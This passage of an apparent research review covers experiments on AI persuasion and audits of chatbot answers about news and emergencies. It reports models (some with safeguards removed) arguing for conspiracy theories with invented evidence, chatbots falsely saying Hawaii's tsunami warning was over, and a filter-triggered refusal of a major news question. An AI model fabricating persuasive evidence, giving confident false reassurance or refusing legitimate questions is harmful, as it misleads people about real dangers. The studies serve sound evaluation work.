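Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. There, the model relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking a person who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The remaining versions could still differ somewhat from one another, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect.

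In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, the full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, while a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons, with no conversation afterwards, lowered it by 11.8, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation.

The general, balanced text in Jagiello and Hills's transmission chains did not reduce the bias, so this message may have worked because it was tailored. The comparison is rough, though, because Jagiello and Hills studied a dreaded technology and the other team studied conspiracy theories.

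People who trusted AI more changed their belief more, but those with relatively low trust still changed theirs by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. They suggest that a person with the same evidence might do as well as a chatbot. But few people have that evidence available, and a friend who knows a lot about vaccines probably knows little about pesticides or bank deposits.

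Even skilled arguers seem to be at a disadvantage against AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive on social and political issues than several kinds of people, including competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The conversations were in writing, where AI has an obvious advantage because it can produce paragraphs of relevant facts in seconds. The experiment did not test speech between people who know each other, which is how word of mouth mostly works.

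### Using the same method to spread false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots persuade people of true things more easily than of false ones, as one might hope if facts are what persuade people. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. The study had no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

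The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. The model lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size could be due to chance. Very large changes were more often towards the truth, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory and 7% when it argued for it.

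In one later conversation, a participant put the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49%. That estimate rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the model corrected its false claims. The rise is about as extreme as a single conversation can produce, and the researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it isn't typical.

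The next table gives the results for all the models when they were told to argue for the theory. A claim counts as false here if an AI fact-checker with web access gave it a low score.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
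| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The last four models had explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to do so and argued against the theory instead, which is why belief fell. An instruction to be accurate cut GPT-4o's effect by about two thirds, partly because in some conversations the model argued against the theory once it started listing facts. The same instruction hardly affected its ability to argue against false theories. Developers can change safeguards with every release, so results about them go out of date quickly, but the table shows that a capable model can refuse this kind of request.

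Models that made more false claims were not more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 changed minds at least as much as Gemini 3 Pro, though its share of false claims was less than half as large. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in each of the three GPT-4o experiments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points. A model can raise belief through framing alone. For example, a chatbot could alarm someone about a food additive by listing true statements about what enormous doses do to rats, and someone fact-checking each claim would find nothing wrong.

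People also seem unable to tell when the chatbot is misleading them. Those who talked with the safeguard-free GPT-4o when it argued for a theory rated its arguments as stronger and learned more new information than those who talked with it when it argued against one. Their trust in AI also rose more. A developer who looked only at user satisfaction would have preferred the misleading version.

Two results are more encouraging. When the safeguard-free model corrected its own false claims, belief fell by 19 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life seldom get one. The second result comes from the fourth experiment, in which Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. The proportion of people ready to post in the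 theory's favour fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after a model argued for it, and that rise could be chance. If real posting works the same way, some of the alarm that a misleading chatbot causes would not spread beyond the person it talked to.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to move people towards a set position, and the researchers compared these people's opinions with those of a group who had no persuasive conversation. An average model in an average setting shifted opinion by 9.4 points.

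The effects faded more than those on conspiracy beliefs. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The official HPV material kept a similar share of its initial effect, 44%, after 45 days. Political opinions and intentions may both depend more on what people have heard recently than a belief about the Moon landing does.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message by GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive than one by GPT-4.5. The fixed message therefore had around two thirds of the effect of a conversation. This is not far from the 79% that Costello and colleagues estimate for their single tailored message, although they stress how much of the effect remains without conversation and Hackenburg's team stresses what conversation adds.

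The studies also agree that facts persuade people. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. The most effective one told the model to give plenty of facts and evidence, and it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added only 0.4 points.

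But the more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. Across all conversations, 81% of the 466,769 claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instructions to use facts, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

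Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of well-supported claims and adds weaker ones. Readers can't easily tell them apart during a conversation, so the weaker claims also help persuade them.

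That would also explain why the accuracy figures differ so much between trials. There is a huge amount of reliable medical text about the HPV vaccine, and GPT-4 Turbo's claims about it scored 95 out of 100 on average. The claims about British politics averaged 77 on a similar scale, though a different AI model scored them. Few solid facts exist in the first days of an outbreak or a chemical spill, so a chatbot that tries to be convincing then, whether to calm people or to alarm them, may be at its least accurate, though none of these experiments tested this.

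### A chatty tone and a button for checking

In *Just the Facts*, conversations with more rapport did not change people's beliefs more. Friendliness may persuade more when the chatbot gives false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People who received a more conversational version of the answer found it more credible.

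A patient who believed the claim about ginger would be too calm about refusing chemotherapy, so a pleasant tone could help a chatbot lower concern about a real risk. However, the study measured credibility, and its participants were helping to test a product and had no treatment decision to make. McVerry's article, published by Penn State University, gives no effect sizes.

The HPV trial seems to show the opposite, because the chatbot that wrote short, chatty messages did worse than the official material straight after the conversation. But that chatbot also wrote less, with 373 words per conversation compared with 821 for the usual-style chatbot and around 600 for the official texts. Parents may have found it pleasant enough but learned too little from it.

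Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw only a small icon with a warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them had to click it to continue. The remaining participants had neither. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

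Where checking was optional, people were not randomly assigned to click, so part of the apparent benefit could come from differences between those who check and those who don't. The people who clicked may already have been suspicious, for example. Still, roughly half of people don't check, even when the answer is absurd and checking takes one click. A worried person who gets a reassuring answer may have even less desire to check it.

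Another approach is to warn people beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to see a general warning before talking with a model that tried to change their views, and the warning gave some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the model would try to change their minds made no clear difference. The two results may be compatible, because *Just the Facts* would have missed a small protective effect. If warnings do work, they could also make people discount good advice, and for a parent with a mistaken fear of a vaccine, that harm would outweigh the protection.

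### Answers without an instruction to persuade

In nearly all of these trials, the researchers told the model to persuade people. They instructed the HPV chatbots to encourage vaccination and gave the models in the political experiments a position to defend. Such trials show how a chatbot can affect people when someone tells it to persuade them, as a health agency or a propagandist might. When someone asks an ordinary chatbot whether a chemical is dangerous, it has no such instruction, and its answer might be balanced, hedged or sycophantic.

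The version of *Just the Facts* that told the model to inform people comes closest to this situation, and it worked as well as the version that told the model to persuade them. This is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people believe without being told to persuade them. But the model was still told to supply counterarguments, and it argued against a belief that was mostly false and that people held at about 80 out of 100, so belief could fall a long way and a decrease was the only sensible change. With a new virus or a troubled bank, the right level of concern may be somewhere in the middle, and the model may not be able to identify it.

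The setting was also unusual because the researchers paid people to take part and, in several trials, fixed the length of the conversation or set a minimum. People in the political experiments talked for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped much sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have such long, demanding conversations about politics on their own. Health may be different because a frightened person has a reason to keep talking. But in that case the user decides what to ask about, and the trials provide little evidence about where that leads.

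In the HPV trials, every increase in willingness also counts as a success. Suppose one parent believed that the vaccine often causes serious harm and learns that this is very rare, while another comes to believe that it has no side effects at all. Both might move from 30 to 80 on the willingness scale. The second parent won't expect a daughter to faint or have a sore arm, and may trust the next answer less if she does. To tell these parents apart, researchers would have to ask each how many children in 10,000 they expect to have a serious reaction, compare the answer with the best estimate, and ask separately how worried they are.

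## Audits and case reports from breaking news and emergencies

The evidence on what chatbots without instructions to persuade tell people about current events comes from audits and news reports. In an audit, people ask commercial chatbots a list of questions and grade the answers. The news reports each describe a single incident. Both show what chatbots said while the facts were new or disputed, but neither measures how worried anyone became.

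### How an audit works

An auditor chooses questions, enters them into several chatbots and has someone compare the answers with facts from another source. The choice of questions probably affects the result most. Some auditors use questions that people have typed into search engines. Others, such as NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, write questions about false stories already circulating. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard takes provably false claims from its own catalogue and words the questions in three ways, including neutral and leading versions.

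Audits that ask only about false stories are a good way to compare chatbots with one another, but they can't show how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. Suppose a chatbot repeats the falsehood in 30% of its answers about false stories and makes mistakes in 5% of its answers to other news questions. If 1 in 100 of its users' questions is about a false story, about 5% of its answers will be wrong, but the audit would report 30%.

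In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that the two experts who rated the answers found 49.6% of them problematic. The researchers designed the questions to "strain" the models towards bad advice (BMJ Future Health, 2026), so the figure isn't a measure of how often chatbots give bad health answers in general.

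An audit's results also depend on who grades the answers. Journalists know the stories well, but many work for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. Graders need a rule for answers that are partly right, such as one that repeats a false story and then adds that nobody has confirmed it.

### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit chatbots' answers to ordinary questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The organisers took the questions from real audience searches and did not pick them for difficulty. They included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Journalists then graded 2,709 answers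 without knowing which chatbot had written them.

At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing (31%), such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context.

For a person asking about a danger, the 20% figure matters more than the 45%. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, three times as many as any other chatbot, which raised the overall figure. But leaving quotations aside, Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors. The journalists found them in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT.

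The results also varied a lot by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake. When the BBC asked "Should I be worried about the bird flu", Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

Some features of the audit probably made the chatbots look worse than they are. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which most people wouldn't add, and the graders worked for the broadcasters whose material the chatbots were using. Other features made the test easier. The organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so few were about stories still developing, and broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the block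 for the test. Nobody graded newspaper articles or search results in the same way, so the audit can't show whether people would have been better informed without a chatbot.

An earlier BBC audit, with answers from December 2024, allows a rough comparison, though the two rounds used different questions and partly different versions of the chatbots. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU (2025) announced that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

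More recently, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models that could search the web about same-day news. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they turned that day's BBC stories in six languages into multiple-choice questions with five options, 2,100 in all.

| Model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
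| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are high for events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier, but they would be lower if the chatbots had to write their own answers, as they do for ordinary users. In a one-day check without the five options, accuracy fell by 11 to 13% for the best models and by 16 to 17% on average. The BBC's pages are also easy for search tools to find. The questions were about details such as dates and places, so a chatbot could get all of them right and still give a poor impression of how dangerous something is.

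Suzgun and colleagues then changed a fact in some of the questions, as a person who misremembers a story might. Models that had answered 88 to 96% of the normal questions correctly answered 19 to 70% of the altered ones correctly, and the most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Chatbots that are accurate on normal questions can therefore be unreliable when the person asking has the story wrong.

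### Questions about false stories

The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits, the share of chatbot responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained access to live web search. The remaining responses, which corrected the claim, therefore also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the false share rose much less, from about 26% to 35%.

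NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of cases in January 2026. The audit tested only ten claims, so one convincing hoax could have changed the result by several percentage points. The audit is therefore weak evidence that chatbots had improved since August.

The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots and four search engines for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. They asked the 30 questions in mid-July 2026 and collected the chatbots' and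 search engines' responses, including the AI summaries that three of the search engines placed above their results.

About three quarters of the chatbots' answers fully debunked the story, meaning that they challenged it at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots told the user that Ukraine had not bombed the monastery.

NPR counted only complete failures when comparing chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story anywhere in its answer, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed most often.

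The standard is lenient toward search engines, because a page with several false links and one accurate one passes, even though the user may never click the accurate one. It is also lenient toward chatbots, because mixed answers, which NPR classed as muddled, counted against them in the debunking figure but not in the comparison with search. In one such answer, Meta AI told a user that the French magazine Le Point had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such report, and the chatbot mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

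Google's AI summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 answers because it didn't produce summaries for most of the 30 questions. Summaries may do worse than chatbots because they condense the results of a quick search, while chatbots can search further and weigh their sources, but NPR did not test this explanation.

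Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. That is a fair criticism of treating the results as an everyday error rate, but it weakens the comparison with search engines much less, because NPR asked both the same questions.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots at an earlier stage in the spread of false stories. From February 2026, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. Many involved pictures and videos. For instance, several models accepted as real a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight from which a passenger had nearly been sucked out.

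Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors don't show how often the chatbots were wrong. The companies also objected to the method. Full Fact used a connection for software developers instead of the ordinary apps, and Google complained that some of the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that the chatbot consistently debunked them, but by then Gemini could draw on Full Fact's articles.

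### Why the results differ

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBU | Common audience searches | Any significant issue | 45% (20% for accuracy) |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Details of same-day BBC stories | Choosing the wrong option | 4 to 31%, depending on the model |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
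| NPR | 15 false stories | Not fully debunking the story | About 25% for chatbots |
| Full Fact | Claims it was about to check | A major error | 39, out of an unknown number |

The EBU's figure is the highest, although its questions were among the easiest, because its graders looked for more kinds of fault. An answer that gave the right death toll with a broken link would fail the EBU's test but pass all the other tests. The EBU's chatbots were also the oldest, and they wrote whole paragraphs in which any sentence could be wrong, whereas the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested only had to choose one of five options.

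NPR found that chatbots did surprisingly well, while Full Fact, which published its results in the same month, found that they made dozens of mistakes. The timing of the questions could explain much of the difference. Some of NPR's stories had been circulating for months, which gave journalists time to debunk them, while Full Fact questioned the chatbots just before its own article appeared. NPR also asked about events, whereas many of Full Fact's questions required the chatbot to recognise a picture.

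Both results are consistent with chatbots handling a false story well after someone has published a correction, but less well before. Unfortunately, people have the most reason to ask about an emergency in its first hours.

### The Pacific tsunami warnings

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast. Authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2.43 pm local time. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, then told users "Hawaii is safe" and said the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3.23 pm because the data showed no significant waves.

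None of this was true. The waves had not yet arrived, and the centre did not downgrade the warning to an advisory until after 10.30 pm. Anyone who believed Grok could have gone back to the shore before the first waves reached it. Four minutes after falsely saying the warning had been cancelled, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Users also complained about wrong information in Google's AI summaries, although one of them had added a search term to make a summary appear.

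The Star's article doesn't name anyone who acted on the false message, and the danger passed without major damage. AAP's *Fake Hawaii 'tsunami' video making waves on Facebook* (2025) confirms that larger waves than usual reached Hawaii but were less severe than expected. This doesn't make Grok's answer any better, because a chatbot that contradicts a warning without evidence is right only by luck, and experts' best judgment at the time was that people should leave the coast.

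Relying on Grok that week could have left a person far too calm about the Hawaiian warning. AAP's article describes an error by people that could have left social media users far too frightened. A Facebook video presented clips of unrelated storms and floods under a caption about the warning.

### Apple's news alerts

In December 2024, Apple's software produced a summary of several BBC news alerts on some iPhones that included the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, was alive and in custody. The summary appeared on the lock screen beside the BBC's logo, so a reader could easily think the BBC had reported it.

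The BBC complained to Apple, and people found other mistaken summaries. In January 2025, about a month after the complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Nobody seems to have acted on the Mangione alert, and a reader could have done little about it.

The false statement reached people unprompted, in a few words, from a source they trusted, more like a headline than a conversation. It did not concern a public danger, but a similar error in an alert about a gas leak could frighten or reassure many people at once. Official alerts written by AI carry the same kind of risk.

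### War and arson in 2026

One topic in Full Fact's trial was the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. As Iranian missiles hit Israel, a video circulated online of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT described it as matching footage from October 2024 of a residential building on fire in Tel Aviv, and named the street. A Gemini model also dated it to October 2024.

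All three answers were false, but they would have affected a worried person differently. Grok's answer would have frightened someone with family in Tel Aviv, while ChatGPT's would have calmed them and was right on the most important point, that the video did not show a new attack. Grading answers only as right or wrong would miss this difference.

Grok and a Gemini model also told Full Fact that a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral was real. *AI's dangerous delusions*, an unsigned WhyThisBuzz article, describes the opposite error, in which Gemini attributed a photograph of graves for more than 100 girls in the Iranian town of Minab to a 2023 earthquake in Turkey. The article is polemical and a weak source for the details. If its account is right, someone who doubted the photograph and sensibly checked it with Gemini would have come away believing the deaths had not happened.

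In March 2026, someone set fire to ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity in Golders Green, London, and an AI-generated picture of the burning ambulances spread online. When Full Fact asked Grok about the picture, Grok wrongly identified it as the real scene. After Full Fact published its article, Grok gave the right answer and cited the article. Full Fact says that such corrections sometimes came days later. It doesn't report that anybody acted on this error or on those about the war.

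Corrections didn't always work. Five of the errors Full Fact recorded continued after it published the facts. In another case, Grok corrected a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

### An outbreak with little evidence

In May 2026, false claims spread quickly after an outbreak of hantavirus on the cruise ship MV Hondius. KFF's *Hantavirus outbreak revives COVID-era false health claims* reports that within hours of the first headlines, a doctor in Texas was promoting the drug ivermectin as a treatment, without evidence. The claims KFF describes were made by people, not chatbots.

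There is hardly any evidence on what chatbots told people about the virus. In *New York Times*, a comment posted in an online health forum about that newspaper's coverage, NPW describes asking ChatGPT whether the outbreak was a hoax to influence American elections. ChatGPT replied that there was no credible evidence for this. The question was easy, and a single answer can't show how well chatbots handled harder ones, such as how easily the virus spreads or whether to cancel a cruise.

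The anecdote still illustrates that correct answers don't make the news, so a collection of incidents will consist almost entirely of failures. Grok probably appears so often because it replies to users in public on X, where journalists can see its mistakes. Most other chatbots answer in private, so if one of them had wrongly told a family in Hawaii that the tsunami warning was over, nobody else might have found out.

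### False alarm and false reassurance

An answer is a false alarm if it makes a danger seem greater than the evidence at the time supports, and a false reassurance if it makes the danger seem smaller. Many errors are neither, because they don't distort how serious the danger seems.

| What the chatbot or summary told people | What was true | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawaii's tsunami warning is over | It was still in force | False reassurance |
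| A photograph of graves in Iran is from an old earthquake | It was reportedly genuine | False reassurance |
| A bird flu vaccine trial is under way | The source was from 2006 | False reassurance, but mild |
| A video shows a missile attack on Tel Aviv | It showed a fire in Glasgow | False alarm |
| A picture shows burning ambulances in London | The attack was real, the picture fake | False alarm, but mild |
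| Luigi Mangione shot himself | He was alive | Neither |
| Francis is the Pope | Leo XIV had succeeded him | Neither |

The EBU's report documents many errors in the last group, such as altered quotations and former ministers described as still in office. These errors make a chatbot less trustworthy, but they don't make anyone more or less afraid of a hazard. A high error rate in an audit therefore doesn't show that chatbots raise or lower concern about risks.

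Full Fact's list seems to lean more towards alarm. By a rough count, about ten of the 33 errors before publication made a scene of fire, violence or war look real, or placed it closer to current events than it was. Hardly any made a danger seem smaller. But Full Fact chooses claims that are false and spreading, and false claims about disasters tend to exaggerate them. A chatbot that accepts such a claim as true can only overstate the danger. To find false reassurance in the same way, auditors would need to ask chatbots about frightening events that really happened.

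Tests built on false stories also cannot show whether a chatbot wrongly dismisses true ones. A chatbot that dismissed every surprising story as misinformation would do extremely well on NewsGuard's and NPR's questions, but it would be dangerous in a real emergency. The EBU's audit included true stories, and Gemini rejected one of them. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked why the astronauts had been stuck, Gemini denied that this had happened. It suggested that the Finnish broadcaster might be thinking of a science fiction film.

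False alarms and false reassurance also do different amounts of harm, depending on the hazard. With a tsunami, false reassurance is much worse, because someone who returns to the beach too soon can die, while a needless trip uphill wastes an evening. With a bank, a false alarm may do more damage, because a rumour can lead customers to withdraw their money. Auditors who give every error the same weight miss these differences.

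### Where the errors come from

A chatbot that relies on its training text can give outdated answers. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the chatbots tested by the EBU still called him the current Pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death, so it had the new information but didn't use it to correct the old.

Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search to measure how much chatbots depend on current pages. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models were still guessing well about events they had no information on. This ability is risky in an emergency. Most tsunami warnings probably end without a disaster, so a chatbot that guesses the outcome will often sound right, even before the waves arrive.

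With search turned on, Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70% of errors to finding the wrong page or no relevant page. They found that models which retrieved a correct source nearly always answered correctly. Retrieval failures were worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89 to 91% for the other languages. Models that answered Hindi questions cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In a flood in northern India, people who asked in Hindi might therefore get details from English pages that differ from what local reporters had written.

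Early in an emergency, a page with the right answer may not exist yet. In the first hours after an earthquake, there may be one official notice, a few short news items that repeat it and many posts from people who are guessing. The official notice also changes. Rescuers keep finding bodies for weeks, so a chatbot that retrieves an article from the second day will give a death toll that is too low. Outdated articles may be why so many answers about the Myanmar earthquake had problems, even though the EBU's broadcasters asked about it two months later. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account.

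A working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, described by NPR, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones were plentiful. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the model has been trained on them. That can't help in the first hours of a breaking event, because developers don't retrain models that quickly.

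Even reliable newspapers can make mistakes when covering breaking news. In June 2025, a story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The cargo airline Cargolux denied it on its website, saying that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. But The Telegraph and News.com.au had reported the claim, and NewsGuard describes how chatbots treated it as fact because it was so widespread. The chatbots may have represented their sources accurately, and they passed on the same false, alarming story that a reader of The Telegraph would have seen.

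In other cases, someone has planted the page a chatbot relies on. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that increasingly imitate legitimate media, and chatbots that absorb and repeat their material. In NPR's test, chatbots mostly cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude's answers that failed to debunk a story cited these sites more often than its answers that succeeded. This fits with bad sources leading to bad answers but doesn't prove it, because the harder questions may have had fewer good sources.

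Researchers at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot presented it as real. A person with sore eyes who asked a chatbot about them might therefore worry about an illness that doesn't exist. Because the disease was invented, no other sources contradicted the fake papers. False claims about a new virus or an obscure chemical could also go uncontradicted for a while.

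A chatbot could instead refuse to answer. In the EBU's audit, the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. The BBC's graders criticised them for failing to say "we don't know" when that was the accurate answer. But refusing can also be a mistake. Copilot declined to tell the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about one of the country's biggest news stories, a doctor accused of abusing patients, apparently because the subject set off a safety filter. A filter that reacts to words such as "attack" or "poison" could leave people without information just when they need it.

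When a chatbot refuses to answer, people also look elsewhere, and the effect of the refusal depends on where they go. After NPR shared the questions Bing had failed with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, which left users with the ordinary links. Google went further for the tsunami, and its spokesperson told reporters that people who searched for it would now see a dedicated alert with up-to-date information.

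## Surveys of who asks chatbots about news and health

Chatbots can directly change concern only among people who read their answers, so their possible effect on a whole society depends on how many people do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report, found that 10% of people across the markets surveyed had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% of people in the same survey got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news websites and apps. Social media and video networks were the main source for 30%.

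In the youngest age group, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Use was also higher among people who follow the news closely, at 18% of the keenest readers and 7% of those who get news once a day. Most users have therefore probably heard about a hazard elsewhere before they ask a chatbot about it. For them, comparing the news alone with the news followed by a chatbot's answer is more useful than comparing a chatbot with a newspaper.

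The use of chatbots for news differs a lot between countries. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the report's co-authors, gives figures of 14% for South Korea and 4% for the United Kingdom, the lowest of any country. Growth was strongest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, while there was none in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. The largest experiments on how chatbots change people's minds took place in two of the countries with no growth, the United States and the United Kingdom.

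### What people ask, and whether they check

Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets where the survey asked about this. They also ask for the latest news (35%), a summary (34%), an assessment of how reliable a news source is (33%) or a version of a story that is easier to understand (30%). Checking sources ranks higher in places with less press freedom or less trust in news, such as Hong Kong, Turkey and Hungary. People who ask follow-up questions choose which part of a story to pursue, so two readers of the same article about a chemical leak could come away from a chatbot with quite different impressions of the leak.

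A caveat that a chatbot omits may still be in the article it used, but only people who open the article will see it. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who don't use the channel for news, and only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for it. Among chatbot users, 42% say they always or often click through. The equivalent for social media is a little under a third (17% divided by the 54% who get news there). The two figures cover different sets of markets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that chatbot users check sources less than other people.

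All of these figures rely on people's memory of what they clicked, and some people probably give the answer that sounds responsible. Chatbot users who click are less likely than users of search or social media to say they want more detail (51%, compared with 59% and 60%), and more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source. If people click because they doubt an answer, they may be least likely to check a smooth answer that leaves out a caveat.

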